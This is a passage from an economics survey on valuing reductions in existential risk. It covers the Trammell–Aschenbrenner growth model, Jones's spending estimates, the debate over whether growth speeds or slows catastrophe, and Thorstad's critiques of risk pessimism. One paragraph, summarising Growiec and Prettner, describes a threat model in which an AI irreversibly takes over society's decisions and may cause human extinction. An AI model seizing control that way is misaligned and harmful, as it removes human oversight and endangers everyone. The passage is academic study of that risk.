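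$$\beta > \frac{\log 0.946}{\log 0.99936} \approx 86.7.$$

Only the proportional fall in risk matters here, so β would be the same if the true risk were ten times smaller and the spending removed the same fraction of it. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the fraction to existential catastrophe, and the 1.85 percent also includes disasters from which civilisation could recover. The same spending may do less to prevent extinction than to prevent five billion deaths.

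They also argue that the estimate shows diminishing returns to safety. Giving up 0.064 percent of consumption removes at least 5.4 percent of the risk. At that rate, giving up about 1.2 percent would remove all of it, so later spending must achieve less. They say this holds if the estimate is correct to within three orders of magnitude. But the argument works only if the share of risk removed by the first sacrifice is larger than the share of consumption given up, so it fails if the estimate is too high by a factor of more than about 85.

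Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, also counts only present lives in his main results. In his model, society spends a share s of its income on safety over a period of years, and a one-time risk of extinction arrives at the end. The best share satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\eta\times\delta\times\frac{\beta V}{u'(c)\,c}.$$

η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more, δ is the risk that remains, and V is the lifetime utility people can still expect after the danger. β here is a discount factor, unrelated to the elasticity above. The last fraction is the value of a life in years of current consumption. Jones puts it at about 180, based on $10 million per life and annual consumption of $56,000 per person.

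For the main calculation, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk at the end of ten years. He assumes that spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. He finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. To include future people, he adds one generation as large as the present population, with each life worth twice the remaining life of an average American today. This raises the recommended spending to 29.5 percent of GDP a year.

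The 15.8 percent can't be right at Jones's own value of life, which is 180 years of income. Spending that share for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income, but it lowers the risk by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth 0.6 years. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in this March 2025 version. Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year when he weighs the cost against the value of life.

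If we count the cost of all ten years and keep the other assumptions, the best level of spending in the main calculation is zero, because the first dollar spent on safety brings only about 42 cents of benefit. With the future generation included, the best level is about 5 percent of GDP a year instead of 29.5 percent.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges. Their average is 8.1 percent of GDP, and about a third give zero. The same mismatch affects these results, and correcting it would lower the average.

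His opening argument doesn't depend on the model. At $10 million per life, a person would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over a decade, that is more than 10 percent of GDP a year. This is a fair rough estimate of the value of removing the whole risk, but how much to spend still depends on how much the spending would reduce it.

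The two studies differ on how much risk a given amount of spending removes. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion is about 0.6 percent of one year's world consumption, and they expect it to reduce risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's main calculation, spending the same share of a year's income reduces risk by about 0.002 percentage points, roughly 45 times less. Neither figure is a measurement, since Jones chose his for illustration and Shulman and Thornley's rests on judgments about particular programmes. But if Shulman and Thornley are even roughly right about the first few hundred billion dollars, the value of present lives alone would justify the spending.

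In a lecture for a wider audience, Leigh reports Jones's findings that spending 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in some calibrations that place no value on future generations, and that the figure is above 8 percent in the "baseline selfish calibration". The 8 percent is the average of Jones's simulations, so it has the same mismatch. Leigh argues separately that future lives matter too, but he doesn't calculate a price that includes them.

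Trammell and Aschenbrenner's v includes the whole future, but at 209 years of consumption it is only slightly higher than the 180 years Jones uses for present lives. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, because they are based on different values for a year of life, and partly because of the 2 percent discount rate. At that rate, a little over half of v at year 75 comes from the following forty years, about as long as the average American alive today can expect to live.

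At a much lower discount rate, the two prices would differ widely. Suppose the planner discounts at 0.1 percent a year and expects utility to stay at its year-75 level with no further danger. Survival is then worth about 4,000 years of consumption at the marginal price. To raise the chance of survival by a hundredth of a percentage point, this planner would give up at most 31 percent of a year's consumption.

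Shulman and Thornley object to basing government policy on valuations of this kind. They argue that it would impose extreme costs on people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept it. They think a policy based on present lives would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

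## How the price and the policy change as a society grows richer

The price of survival rises at every date in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model because technological progress makes the future worth more. A more advanced society could match a less advanced one's hazard year by year and still consume more. With α at 1 and β at 2, doubling technology allows 41 percent more consumption at the same hazard.

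Growth also lowers the marginal utility of consumption, so each unit given up for safety is a smaller loss. Both changes favour safety. But technology makes the world more dangerous at any given consumed share x, so it isn't obvious whether the hazard will rise or fall.

### The rise and fall of risk

Until the switching date, when the first sacrifice for safety becomes worth making, society consumes its whole potential and the hazard grows at the rate αg, where g is the growth rate of technology. After that date, solving the first-order condition for the hazard gives

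$$\delta_t = \frac{C_t^{\,1-\gamma}}{\beta\,v_t}.$$

If γ exceeds 1, the numerator falls as consumption grows and the denominator rises with v, so the hazard falls. Economists call this kind of inverted U a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for income inequality.

Solving the model numerically with the published parameters gives these paths:

| Year | Potential consumption, A | Share consumed, x | Consumption, C | Price of survival, v | Hazard per year |
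|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 | 50 | 0.024% |
| 75 | 9.0 | 100% | 9.0 | 70 | 0.108% |
| 100 | 14.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 73 | 0.177% |
| 150 | 40 | 54% | 22 | 77 | 0.139% |
| 200 | 109 | 29% | 32 | 81 | 0.109% |
| 300 | 807 | 8.5% | 68 | 87 | 0.069% |
| 400 | 5,962 | 2.5% | 149 | 91 | 0.045% |

The hazard peaks just after year 100. By year 400, society gives up 97.5 percent of what it could consume, yet it consumes ten times as much as it did when the hazard peaked. The added sacrifice comes out of growth in what society could consume, so nobody's consumption has to fall.

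Trammell and Aschenbrenner report that civilisation has about a 65 percent chance of never suffering a man-made catastrophe from year 75 onward. Most of the danger comes after the peak in year 100. The cumulative hazard over the whole period is about 0.43. The 25 years before the peak contribute only 0.035 of this, the next three centuries about 0.28, and everything after year 400 about 0.11.

Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", meaning a dangerous period that civilisation passes through once. Thorstad complains that people mostly assert this idea without a strong defence, but the Kuznets curve offers an economic reason to expect such a period. In this calibration the period is long, with the hazard staying above its year-75 level for about 130 years and then declining so slowly that it takes well over a century to halve. The 65 percent isn't a forecast, since the parameters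 are partly illustrative.

### Why the threshold is at γ = 1

The formula for the hazard also shows why the curvature of utility decides whether civilisation can survive indefinitely. When γ is above 1, flow utility has a ceiling of 1/(γ − 1). A civilisation that enjoyed that utility forever, at no risk, would be worth

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{\rho(\gamma-1)},$$

which is 100 in the simulation. As v approaches this ceiling it stops growing, while C^(1−γ) keeps falling exponentially. The hazard therefore falls exponentially too, and an exponentially falling hazard adds up to a finite total.

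When γ is below 1, utility has no upper bound, and both utility and the value of the future eventually grow in proportion to C^(1−γ). The numerator and the denominator then rise at the same rate, and the hazard settles at a positive constant. The planner keeps giving up a larger share of consumption, but only enough to offset the growing danger of the technology.

When the elasticity of marginal utility is exactly 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption and the numerator is always 1. In that case v grows roughly in proportion to time, so the hazard falls roughly as 1/t, which is too slow to give civilisation a positive chance of surviving forever. The table gives the limits in general and for α = 1, β = 2 and ρ = g = 2 percent.

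| Long-run behaviour | γ > 1 (numbers for 1.5) | γ = 1 | γ < 1 (numbers for 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of x | $-\frac{\alpha+\gamma-1}{\beta+\gamma-1}g$, or −1.2% | $-\frac{\alpha}{\beta}g$, or −1% | $-\frac{\alpha}{\beta}g$, or −1% |
| Growth of C | $\frac{\beta-\alpha}{\beta+\gamma-1}g$, or 0.8% | $\frac{\beta-\alpha}{\beta}g$, or 1% | $\frac{\beta-\alpha}{\beta}g$, or 1% |
| Growth rate of v | approaches 0, with v at its ceiling | approaches 0, but v has no ceiling | $\frac{(\beta-\alpha)(1-\gamma)}{\beta}g$, or 0.5% |
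| Hazard | falls at $\frac{(\beta-\alpha)(\gamma-1)}{\beta+\gamma-1}g$, or 0.4% a year | approaches $\frac{\rho}{(\beta-\alpha)g\,t}$, or 1/t | settles at $\frac{(1-\gamma)(\rho-g_v)}{\beta+\gamma-1}$, or 0.5% a year |
| Chance of surviving forever | positive | zero | zero |

Here g_v is the long-run growth rate of v. With the hazard at 1/t, the chance of surviving from year 1,000 to year 10,000 is about one in ten, as is the chance of surviving from year 10,000 to year 100,000. The cumulative chance of survival therefore shrinks towards zero, even though each year is safer than the last.

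The chance of survival rises gradually as γ increases above 1. If γ is 1.5, a hazard of 0.1 percent that falls by 0.4 percent a year adds up to 0.25 over all future years, which leaves a 78 percent chance of survival. If γ were 1.1, the long-run rate of decline would be about 0.095 percent a year, and the same starting hazard would leave only a 35 percent chance.

The threshold does not depend on the discount rate. A higher discount rate lowers the ceiling on v and leads the planner to tolerate more risk at every date, but if γ exceeds 1, the hazard still falls at the same long-run rate.

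The threshold depends on how the hazard responds to technology. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop the constant exponents and prove that when γ is above 1 and optimal consumption grows without limit, the hazard must fall to zero. To conclude that survival is possible, they also need consumption to grow fast enough. If the hazard is proportional to total consumption, so that better technology never makes consumption safer, the planner eventually stops consumption from growing. The hazard then never falls to zero, and catastrophe is certain in the long run whatever the value of γ.

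### What expected growth does to policy today

Because v covers the whole future, news about later growth changes it immediately. Suppose that at year 125 of the simulation the planner learns that technology will grow by 4 percent a year from then on instead of 2. Nobody is richer yet, but the price of survival rises from about 75 to 78. The planner responds by cutting the consumed share from 73.4 to about 72.1 percent, and the hazard that year falls by about 3.5 percent.

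That is a small response to a doubling of growth, because utility at year 125 is already about three-quarters of the way to its ceiling and richer descendants add little to the value of the future. At year 75, the same news wouldn't change safety spending, because even the highest possible v wouldn't justify any.

Many people who worry about the distant future argue for a lower discount rate, which also raises v. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare the effect of lowering the discount rate with that of improving technology. Late in the simulation, a permanent 10 percent increase in technology lowers the hazard at each later date by about 2 percent, whereas cutting ρ by a tenth, from 2 to 1.8 percent, lowers it by about 8 percent. They describe the effects as comparable in scale, but with γ at 1.5, cutting ρ clearly has the larger effect. With the same α and β, the effects would be equal at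 a γ of 3.

### When ideas have prices too

In Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, ideas for consumption and ideas for safety have shadow prices of their own. If B is the stock of safety ideas, the price of one more satisfies

$$\rho\,p_b = \frac{dp_b}{dt} + \varphi\,\frac{\dot B}{B}\,p_b + \frac{\alpha\beta\,v\,M\,\delta}{B}.$$

The left side is the return the planner requires. The right side contains the capital gain, the idea's contribution to later discoveries, and the reduction in the hazard, valued at v. M is the probability of survival. In this draft, α measures how strongly ideas raise output and β measures how strongly safety goods lower the hazard. These differ from the exponents labelled α and β in the 2024 version.

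The price of every safety idea depends on the price of survival, and would be zero without it. The price of survival also lowers the price of consumption ideas, because they raise the hazard as well as utility. A planner who values the future more will move both workers and scientists towards safety.

Unlike the 2024 planner, the 2019 planner never waits for a switching date. The hazard is

$$\delta_t = \bar\delta\,C_t^{\varepsilon}H_t^{-\beta},$$

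where C and H are the total output of consumption and safety goods. With no safety goods at all, the hazard would be infinite, so some spending is always worthwhile. The ratio of safety workers to consumption workers is βδṽ/(1 − εδṽ), where ṽ is the value of survival in years of consumption. If the expected annual loss from catastrophe, δṽ, is 10 percent of consumption and both exponents are 1, a tenth of all workers should make safety goods.

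The difference ε − β, which Aschenbrenner calls the scale effect, determines how the hazard changes when both kinds of output grow together. With fixed shares of workers and scientists in each sector, the hazard grows at ε − β times the growth rate of total output. If ε − β is 0.1 and total output grows by 3 percent a year, the hazard rises by 0.3 percent a year.

When ε is smaller than β, growth makes the world safer by itself, and the hazard falls exponentially without any special concern for safety. In this case, curvature only determines where the workers and scientists go. They all move into safety in the limit if

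$$\gamma > 1+(\beta-\varepsilon)\left(\frac{1-\varphi}{\alpha\lambda}+1\right),$$

where φ and λ describe how research produces new ideas. The threshold is 1 again when ε equals β. Below it, safety's share of workers and scientists shrinks towards zero.

A moderately positive scale effect produces the Kuznets curve. If the effect is too large and the returns to research diminish too quickly, no allocation can prevent an eventual catastrophe. The 2024 version rules out this case by assuming that β exceeds α in its own hazard function. The optimistic conclusion about growth therefore depends on the assumption that safety can always outpace danger at a tolerable cost.

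### The case for faster growth

If risk rises and then falls as technology advances, reaching the safe part sooner looks attractive. The objection is that faster growth also brings the dangerous technologies sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer it by adding up the hazard over levels of technology instead of over years:

$$X=\int_0^\infty \delta_t\,dt=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\delta_A\left(\frac{dA}{dt}\right)^{-1}dA.$$

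X is cumulative risk, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). A level of technology with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year adds 0.01 to X if society spends ten years there, and 0.005 if it spends five. Faster growth shortens the time spent at every level. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains the 2019 draft in the same way. Faster growth raises annual risk, but society faces that risk for fewer years before it is rich enough to concentrate on safety.

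If the growth rate of technology doubled permanently at year 75, cumulative risk from then on would fall by at least half, since the planner would also become slightly more careful. The chance of long-run survival would rise from 65 percent to at least 80 percent. If the growth rate halved instead, the chance would fall to 42 percent or less.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate the effect of a smaller change, a sudden ten-year leap in technology at year 75. The leap removes the hazard of the ten skipped years, and the rest of the path stays the same but comes ten years earlier. This raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

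If a temporary boom made technology 10 percent better for one year before it returned to its old path, society would not skip any part of that path. The boom would raise that year's hazard by 10 percent if it came at year 75, but after the switching date it would lower the hazard by about 2 percent, because a richer society would spend more on safety.

Stagnation gives the starkest comparison, since even a small constant hazard eventually makes catastrophe certain. Growth that is too slow has the same result. If technology grows like a power of time, t^k, long-run survival requires

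$$k>\frac{\beta+\gamma-1}{(\beta-\alpha)(\gamma-1)},$$

or k above 5 in the simulation. (The December 2024 version prints α − β in the denominator, which has the wrong sign.)

But growth can take a long time to improve the odds of survival. If technology stopped at its year-75 level, the hazard would stay at 0.108 percent. If growth continued, the hazard would climb well above that level before falling. A civilisation that stopped would therefore have a better chance of still existing for about the next 270 years, after which the growing civilisation would have the better odds. Someone who cares mainly about the next century could accept the whole model and still think that stopping was safer.

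When γ is below 1, growth can shorten civilisation's expected life. With γ at 0.5 and the other parameters unchanged, the hazard settles at 0.5 percent a year, and at that rate civilisation would last another 200 years on average. A society that stayed at the simulation's starting level of technology could expect to last more than 4,000 years.

A forum post, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suggests that the case for speed fails if the peak is high enough, as it might be with advanced AI. This is partly right, because a very high peak leaves little chance of reaching the safe side at any speed, which makes it more attractive to stay on the near side for as long as possible. But a civilisation that is going to cross the peak anyway still does better to cross it quickly. The post also proposes spending more on safety without changing the growth rate. The model allows this,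 and the planner should do it too wherever such spending passes the first-order condition.

### When policy doesn't keep up

The argument depends on safety policy becoming stricter as technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which policy doesn't respond to technology. Suppose the hazard is A times x, but x now falls as (1 + t)^(−2) however fast technology grows. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and civilisation has about a 14 percent chance of surviving. If technology grows like (1 + t)^1.5 instead, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of surviving is zero.

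Some safeguards are hard to speed up. Treaties take years to negotiate, and regulators learn partly from experience. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently severe and lasting policy failures could overturn their result, and they note Shulman and Thornley's view that actual policy is far from optimal even at a conventional discount rate. The 65 percent chance of survival assumes optimal policy, so such failures would presumably lower it.

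Their result also concerns speeding up all technologies without changing their order. Speeding up only the dangerous ones could easily raise the risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* argues, conversely, that developing protective technologies a few years ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

Delay may have a further benefit that the 2024 model leaves out. In that model, safety spending lowers the hazard only at the moment it is made, whereas Gan's models of AI development let safety knowledge build up. In one plan from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a lab first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path. Because computing power keeps growing, a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for capability research, instead of half,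 and can put the rest into more safety research.

In Gan's scenario, a plan of this kind lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. The delay prolongs exposure to the models already in use, but the extra knowledge reduces risk by more than the longer exposure adds. The 8 percent figure assumes a minimum productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Still, the example shows that slowing down can reduce risk even when the regulator does the right thing.

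Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a more serious failure, in which there is no later policy. An AI able to do every economically valuable task takes over society's main decisions, and people can't take control back. If its goals match human flourishing, it maximises long-run human utility in a fast-growing economy. If they don't, extinction may follow immediately, or later, when the AI gains a new capability or a growing risk is realised.

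The Kuznets curve depends on a richer society choosing more safety. After an AI takeover, growth still makes people richer for as long as they survive, but their willingness to give up consumption no longer affects the hazard. The integral for v still measures what survival is worth to them. The AI would place a different shadow price on human survival, based on how much their survival contributes to its goals, and that price could be zero or negative.

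In this model, society has to spend on reducing the risk before the takeover, when it is relatively poor. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would pay a great deal to lower the risk, and might prefer not to build the AI if the risk can't be reduced to zero. Their conclusion assumes that a takeover is irreversible. If people could correct a badly aligned AI afterwards, later wealth could buy some safety.

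### Risk from developing technology

So far the hazard has been mainly state risk, from the technology society already has. To cover transition risk as well, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of development to the hazard function:

$$\delta_t=\bar\delta A_t^{\alpha}\left(\frac{dA_t}{dt}\right)^{\zeta}x_t^{\beta}.$$

The exponent ζ measures how sharply the annual hazard rises with speed. Without a policy response, doubling the speed multiplies the annual hazard by 2^ζ and halves the time spent at each level, so it multiplies the risk of getting through a given stretch of technology by 2^(ζ−1). Speed does not affect this risk if ζ is 1, but doubling the speed raises it by 41 percent if ζ is 1.5.

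Once the planner is already giving up consumption for safety, faster development also leads to stricter policy. A brief acceleration then lowers cumulative risk as long as

$$\zeta<1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma-1}.$$

If β is 2 and γ is 1.5, the limit on ζ rises from 1 to 5. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed of development would then cut the risk over that stretch by about 38 percent instead of raising it. The formula ignores any change in v, which could rise or fall because faster development is no longer always good for the future.

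This reassurance doesn't apply to the present in the paper's simulation. At year 75 the planner spends nothing on safety, so the limit on ζ is still 1.

The formula also makes it unusually cheap to protect against many experiments at once. If β is 2, halving x for one year removes three-quarters of the risk from everything developed that year, whether that is one technology or ten. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works roughly like this because one system covers every laboratory, but protective equipment has to be supplied to each laboratory separately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and present the model as a limited illustration of how policy can change the effect of speed.

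If all risk comes from development, stopping completely is the safest course, even when slower growth is no safer. A society that slows down still runs every experiment eventually, while one that stops never runs the most advanced ones. In Jones's models, where ζ is effectively 1, the planner may therefore stop at some level of technology, but the speed of getting there doesn't affect the total risk.

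In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner frame the argument around the growth rate that minimises cumulative risk. They write in the abstract that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk up to that rate, beyond which society has to accept more risk in exchange for more consumption. In the December 2024 abstract, they put more weight on the claim that acceleration usually lowers risk unless policy fails badly or acceleration itself creates danger.

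The safest growth rate may be finite, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the revision. If the hazard from experiments rises more than proportionally with their speed, faster growth adds to that risk but shortens exposure to existing technology. The safest growth rate is above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

As a simple example, suppose there is no safety policy and existing technology carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Development adds a hazard that rises with the square of the growth rate and equals 0.025 percent a year at 2 percent growth. The table gives the cumulative hazard while technology doubles once.

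| Growth rate | Years to double | From existing technology | From development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 0.035 | 0.009 | 0.043 |
| 4% | 17 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| 8% | 9 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.043 |

2PM concludes that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. This conclusion goes further than the quoted passage, which says only that the safest growth rate is positive. In the example, a society growing at 8 percent a year would become safer by slowing to 4 percent.

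## Valuing large, temporary and repeated reductions in risk

A treaty, a vaccine programme or a change in the growth rate can alter the hazard for decades, whereas v is the price of survival probability at a single date. The price is exact for a change of any size at that date, but changes at several dates interact because v at each date depends on later risks.

### A large change at one date

Expected welfare from date t onward is S times v, so raising the survival probability S at that date from 0.6 to 0.9 is worth exactly 0.3 times v, as long as later consumption and risk stay the same. Only the conversion into money becomes less accurate for large changes.

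A measure that lowers the hazard over a longer period saves a little survival probability at each moment, at a price that may change. Let δ′ be the hazard with the measure, S′ the survival probability with it, and v the price *without* it. If consumption doesn't change, the total gain at date 0 is

$$\Delta W=\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,S'_t\,(\delta_t-\delta'_t)\,v_t\,dt.$$

Differentiating e^(−ρt)S′v and integrating gives this result. The new survival probability appears because safer early years make civilisation more likely to reach the later ones. The old survival probability would also work with the new prices. Using old values for both leaves out the interaction between risk reductions at different dates.

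### Two dangers in a row

Suppose civilisation must get through two successive dangers, each with a 20 percent chance of ending it, before it reaches a future worth 100. Nothing of value happens before then, and the planner doesn't discount.

| Dangers removed | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | |
| First only | 80 | 16 |
| Second only | 80 | 16 |
| Both | 100 | 36 |

Removing both dangers adds 36, which is 4 more than the sum of the gains from removing each alone. While the second danger remains, surviving the first is worth 80, so removing the first adds 0.2 times 80, or 16. Once the second is gone, surviving the first is worth 100, so removing the first adds 20. The extra 4 comes from the 4 percent of cases in which both dangers would have been fatal and removing only one would have achieved nothing.

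Safety measures at different dates therefore make each other more valuable. With ten such dangers in a row, the expected value is 10.7. Removing one danger adds 2.7, while removing all ten adds 89.3, about 33 times as much.

### Ten safe years or permanent safety

With a constant utility of 1, a discount rate of 0.02 and a hazard of 0.001, the price of survival is 47.6. Removing the risk for ten years adds 0.001 times 47.6 per year, or about 0.43 in total when discounted to the start. Permanent safety raises the price to 50, a gain of 2.38. The table also gives the gains for a more patient planner.

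| Risk removed for | Gain at ρ = 2% | Gain at ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 10 years | 0.43 | 5.0 |
| 100 years | 2.06 | 47.6 |
| Forever | 2.38 | 500 |

At a discount rate of 2 percent, a safe century provides 86 percent of the benefit of permanent safety, but at 0.1 percent it provides less than a tenth. How long a safety measure will last therefore matters much more to a patient planner.

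With no discounting at all, the price is u/δ, and T safe years add

$$\delta\times\frac{u}{\delta}\times T = uT.$$

The hazard cancels, so ten safe years are worth exactly ten years of welfare, however dangerous the world is.

### Why a safe century may be worth only a century

Philosophers know this result from a model that divides time into centuries. Ord (2014) used it in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* to show that the value of reducing existential risk can be "large, but not overwhelming". *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) credits the model to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, but Adamczewski says in the comments on the paper's forum version that the model is entirely Ord's.

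Let each century be worth w if civilisation survives it, let the risk per century be r, and ignore time discounting. Getting through this century's danger is then worth

$$w+w(1-r)+w(1-r)^2+\dots=\frac{w}{r}.$$

If a measure removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone, it raises the survival probability by fr. Its value is fr times w/r, which is fw. Removing the whole risk is therefore worth exactly one century, whatever the level of risk. Removing a 20 percent risk raises the survival probability far more than removing a 0.1 percent risk, but the future is worth only five centuries at the higher risk, compared with a thousand at the lower.

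The result is easier to understand given that civilisation faces the same prospects at the end of a safe century as it does today, so it has gained only one extra century.

In *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023), the philosopher David Thorstad uses the simple model to challenge two beliefs that are often held together. One is existential risk pessimism, the view that risk this century is very high, say 20 percent. Many pessimists also think that reducing the risk has astronomical value, far above that of fighting poverty or disease. In the model, a higher risk doesn't change the value of removing a given *fraction* of it, and it lowers the value of removing a given number of percentage points. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 50 years if the risk is 0.2 percent a century, but only half a year if it is 20 percent.

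Small reductions in risk don't look astronomically valuable either. Removing a trillionth of this century's risk is worth a trillionth of a century, or about one year of one person's life in a population of ten billion. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

This holds only without time discounting. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, ten safe years are worth 0.43 if the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, 3.0 if it is 1 percent and 7.6 if it is 10 percent. The value rises with the hazard towards a limit of 9.1, the discounted welfare of those ten years. A planner who discounts, like Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, therefore reaches the intuitive conclusion that safety is worth more in a more dangerous world.

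### Growing value and lasting reductions

Later centuries may be better than this one or have more people. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth under several assumptions about growth. The results are in units of the present century's value.

| Value of the Nth century | 20% risk | 2% risk | 0.2% risk | 0.02% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
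| Grows with N | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Grows with N² | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Grows with N³ | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth raises the value at every level of risk, but it also means that pessimism about risk reduces the value more. With growth, most of the value lies in distant centuries, which a civilisation facing a 20 percent risk every century is very unlikely to reach.

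Exponential growth can make the value infinite. At a risk of 20 percent a century, growth in value of 25 percent a century, or about 0.2 percent a year, is enough. Thorstad finds it implausible that such growth could continue forever, and points out that a person with a million times another's wealth isn't a million times better off. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's calibration, utility per person has a ceiling, so lasting growth in value would have to come from a growing population.

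A cubic rise could come from settling space in every direction at a constant speed. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) discusses a model by Christian Tarsney in which settlers expand at a tenth of the speed of light. In the model, a long-term project beats a typical global health project if extinction risk is below about 1.3 percent a century. Thorstad finds that this threshold falls to about 0.15 percent if each colony needs a thousand years to develop before sending out settlers.

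He also cites a projection by Geruso and Spears that at most about 30 billion more people will be born if fertility stays below replacement. This would limit the price of survival however safe the future was, although a percentage point of survival probability could still be worth up to 300 million lives.

A reduction in risk might also last beyond this century. If it removes the fraction f of the risk in *every* century, and value is constant, its worth is

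$$\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{w}{r}.$$

If the risk is 20 percent per century, a lasting cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, a cut of nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries, and a cut of 99 percent is worth 495. The value rises faster than the cut because each safer century makes safety in the others more valuable, as with the two dangers. Thorstad doubts that anything done today could have such an effect on distant centuries. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to reductions of varying persistence and to more complicated paths of risk.

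### The charge that analysts ignore background risk

Thorstad also objects that many calculations value the future as if the danger under study were the only one. His *Three mistakes* discusses an estimate by Nick Bostrom, who supposes that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, which would make 10 quadrillion future lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save the equivalent of 100 million lives.

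This multiplication uses the size of the future if nothing goes wrong later, but v is the *expected* value given the risks that remain. If every century carries a 20 percent risk, the expected future is five centuries long and contains 5 billion lives. Bostrom's small reduction is then worth 50 lives. If the risk is 0.1 percent a century, the reduction is worth 10,000 lives. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting the whole billion years, civilisation would need a risk below about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad prints 1.6.)

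He makes the same correction to an estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion on biosecurity. They assume that the spending removes 1 percent of the risk of a biological catastrophe that ends civilisation, and that 10 billion people would otherwise live on for a million years. One of their models puts the biological risk at between 0.005 and 0.014 percent a century, which gives a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculates this cost for two levels of total risk:

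| Total risk per century | Reduction lasts in every century | Reduction lasts one century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| 20% | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

A one-century reduction in risk saves life-years equal to the gain in survival probability times the expected future. Raising total risk from 1 to 20 percent shrinks that future, which multiplies the cost per life-year by 20. For a lasting reduction, the cost rises about 400-fold, because civilisation also has fewer centuries in which to benefit. Thorstad takes about $100 per life-year as a benchmark for the best global health charities. Some of the higher costs would still pass the tests that governments use, since many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars.

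Thorstad is right about the method, which matches the costate formula, but the 20 percent figure is more questionable. He supports it with Ord's estimate of one in six, which covers only the period up to 2100. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* pointed out that applying this estimate to every later century is an extra assumption, and Thorstad agreed that his terminology was somewhat misleading on this point.

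### If the danger passes

Risk might be high now and fall later, perhaps because richer societies buy more safety. Thorstad models this "time of perils" as N centuries of high risk followed by permanently lower risk. The table gives his values, in centuries, for cutting this century's risk by a tenth when risk during the dangerous period is 20 percent.

| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
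|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing risk during a dangerous period has large value only if the period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever happens today and would do better to enjoy the time left.

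A short dangerous period also reverses the effect of pessimism, making a reduction in risk worth more when the risk is higher. Suppose the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1 percent per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the risk during the dangerous period is 20 percent per century, but only about 2 centuries if it is 2 percent. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth 0.4 centuries at 20 percent risk and 1.4 at 2 percent, so pessimism again lowers its value.

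The difference arises because only later risks lower v in the costate formula. A higher risk this century means there is more risk to remove. Someone can therefore be very pessimistic about this century and still put a high value on safety, but not if they expect the same danger to continue for long. How long the danger will last and how low the risk will then fall are empirical questions.

Even Thorstad's lowest later risk, 0.01 percent a century, makes extinction certain eventually. Civilisation would last another million years on average, which is near the low end for a typical species. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a forum comment on a related model, calculates that if the risk were 0.01 percent a *year* instead, the chance of surviving another million years would be about 10⁻⁴³. The commenter objects that a constant minimum risk amounts to assuming that no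 advanced civilisation can last.

### Uncertainty about later risk

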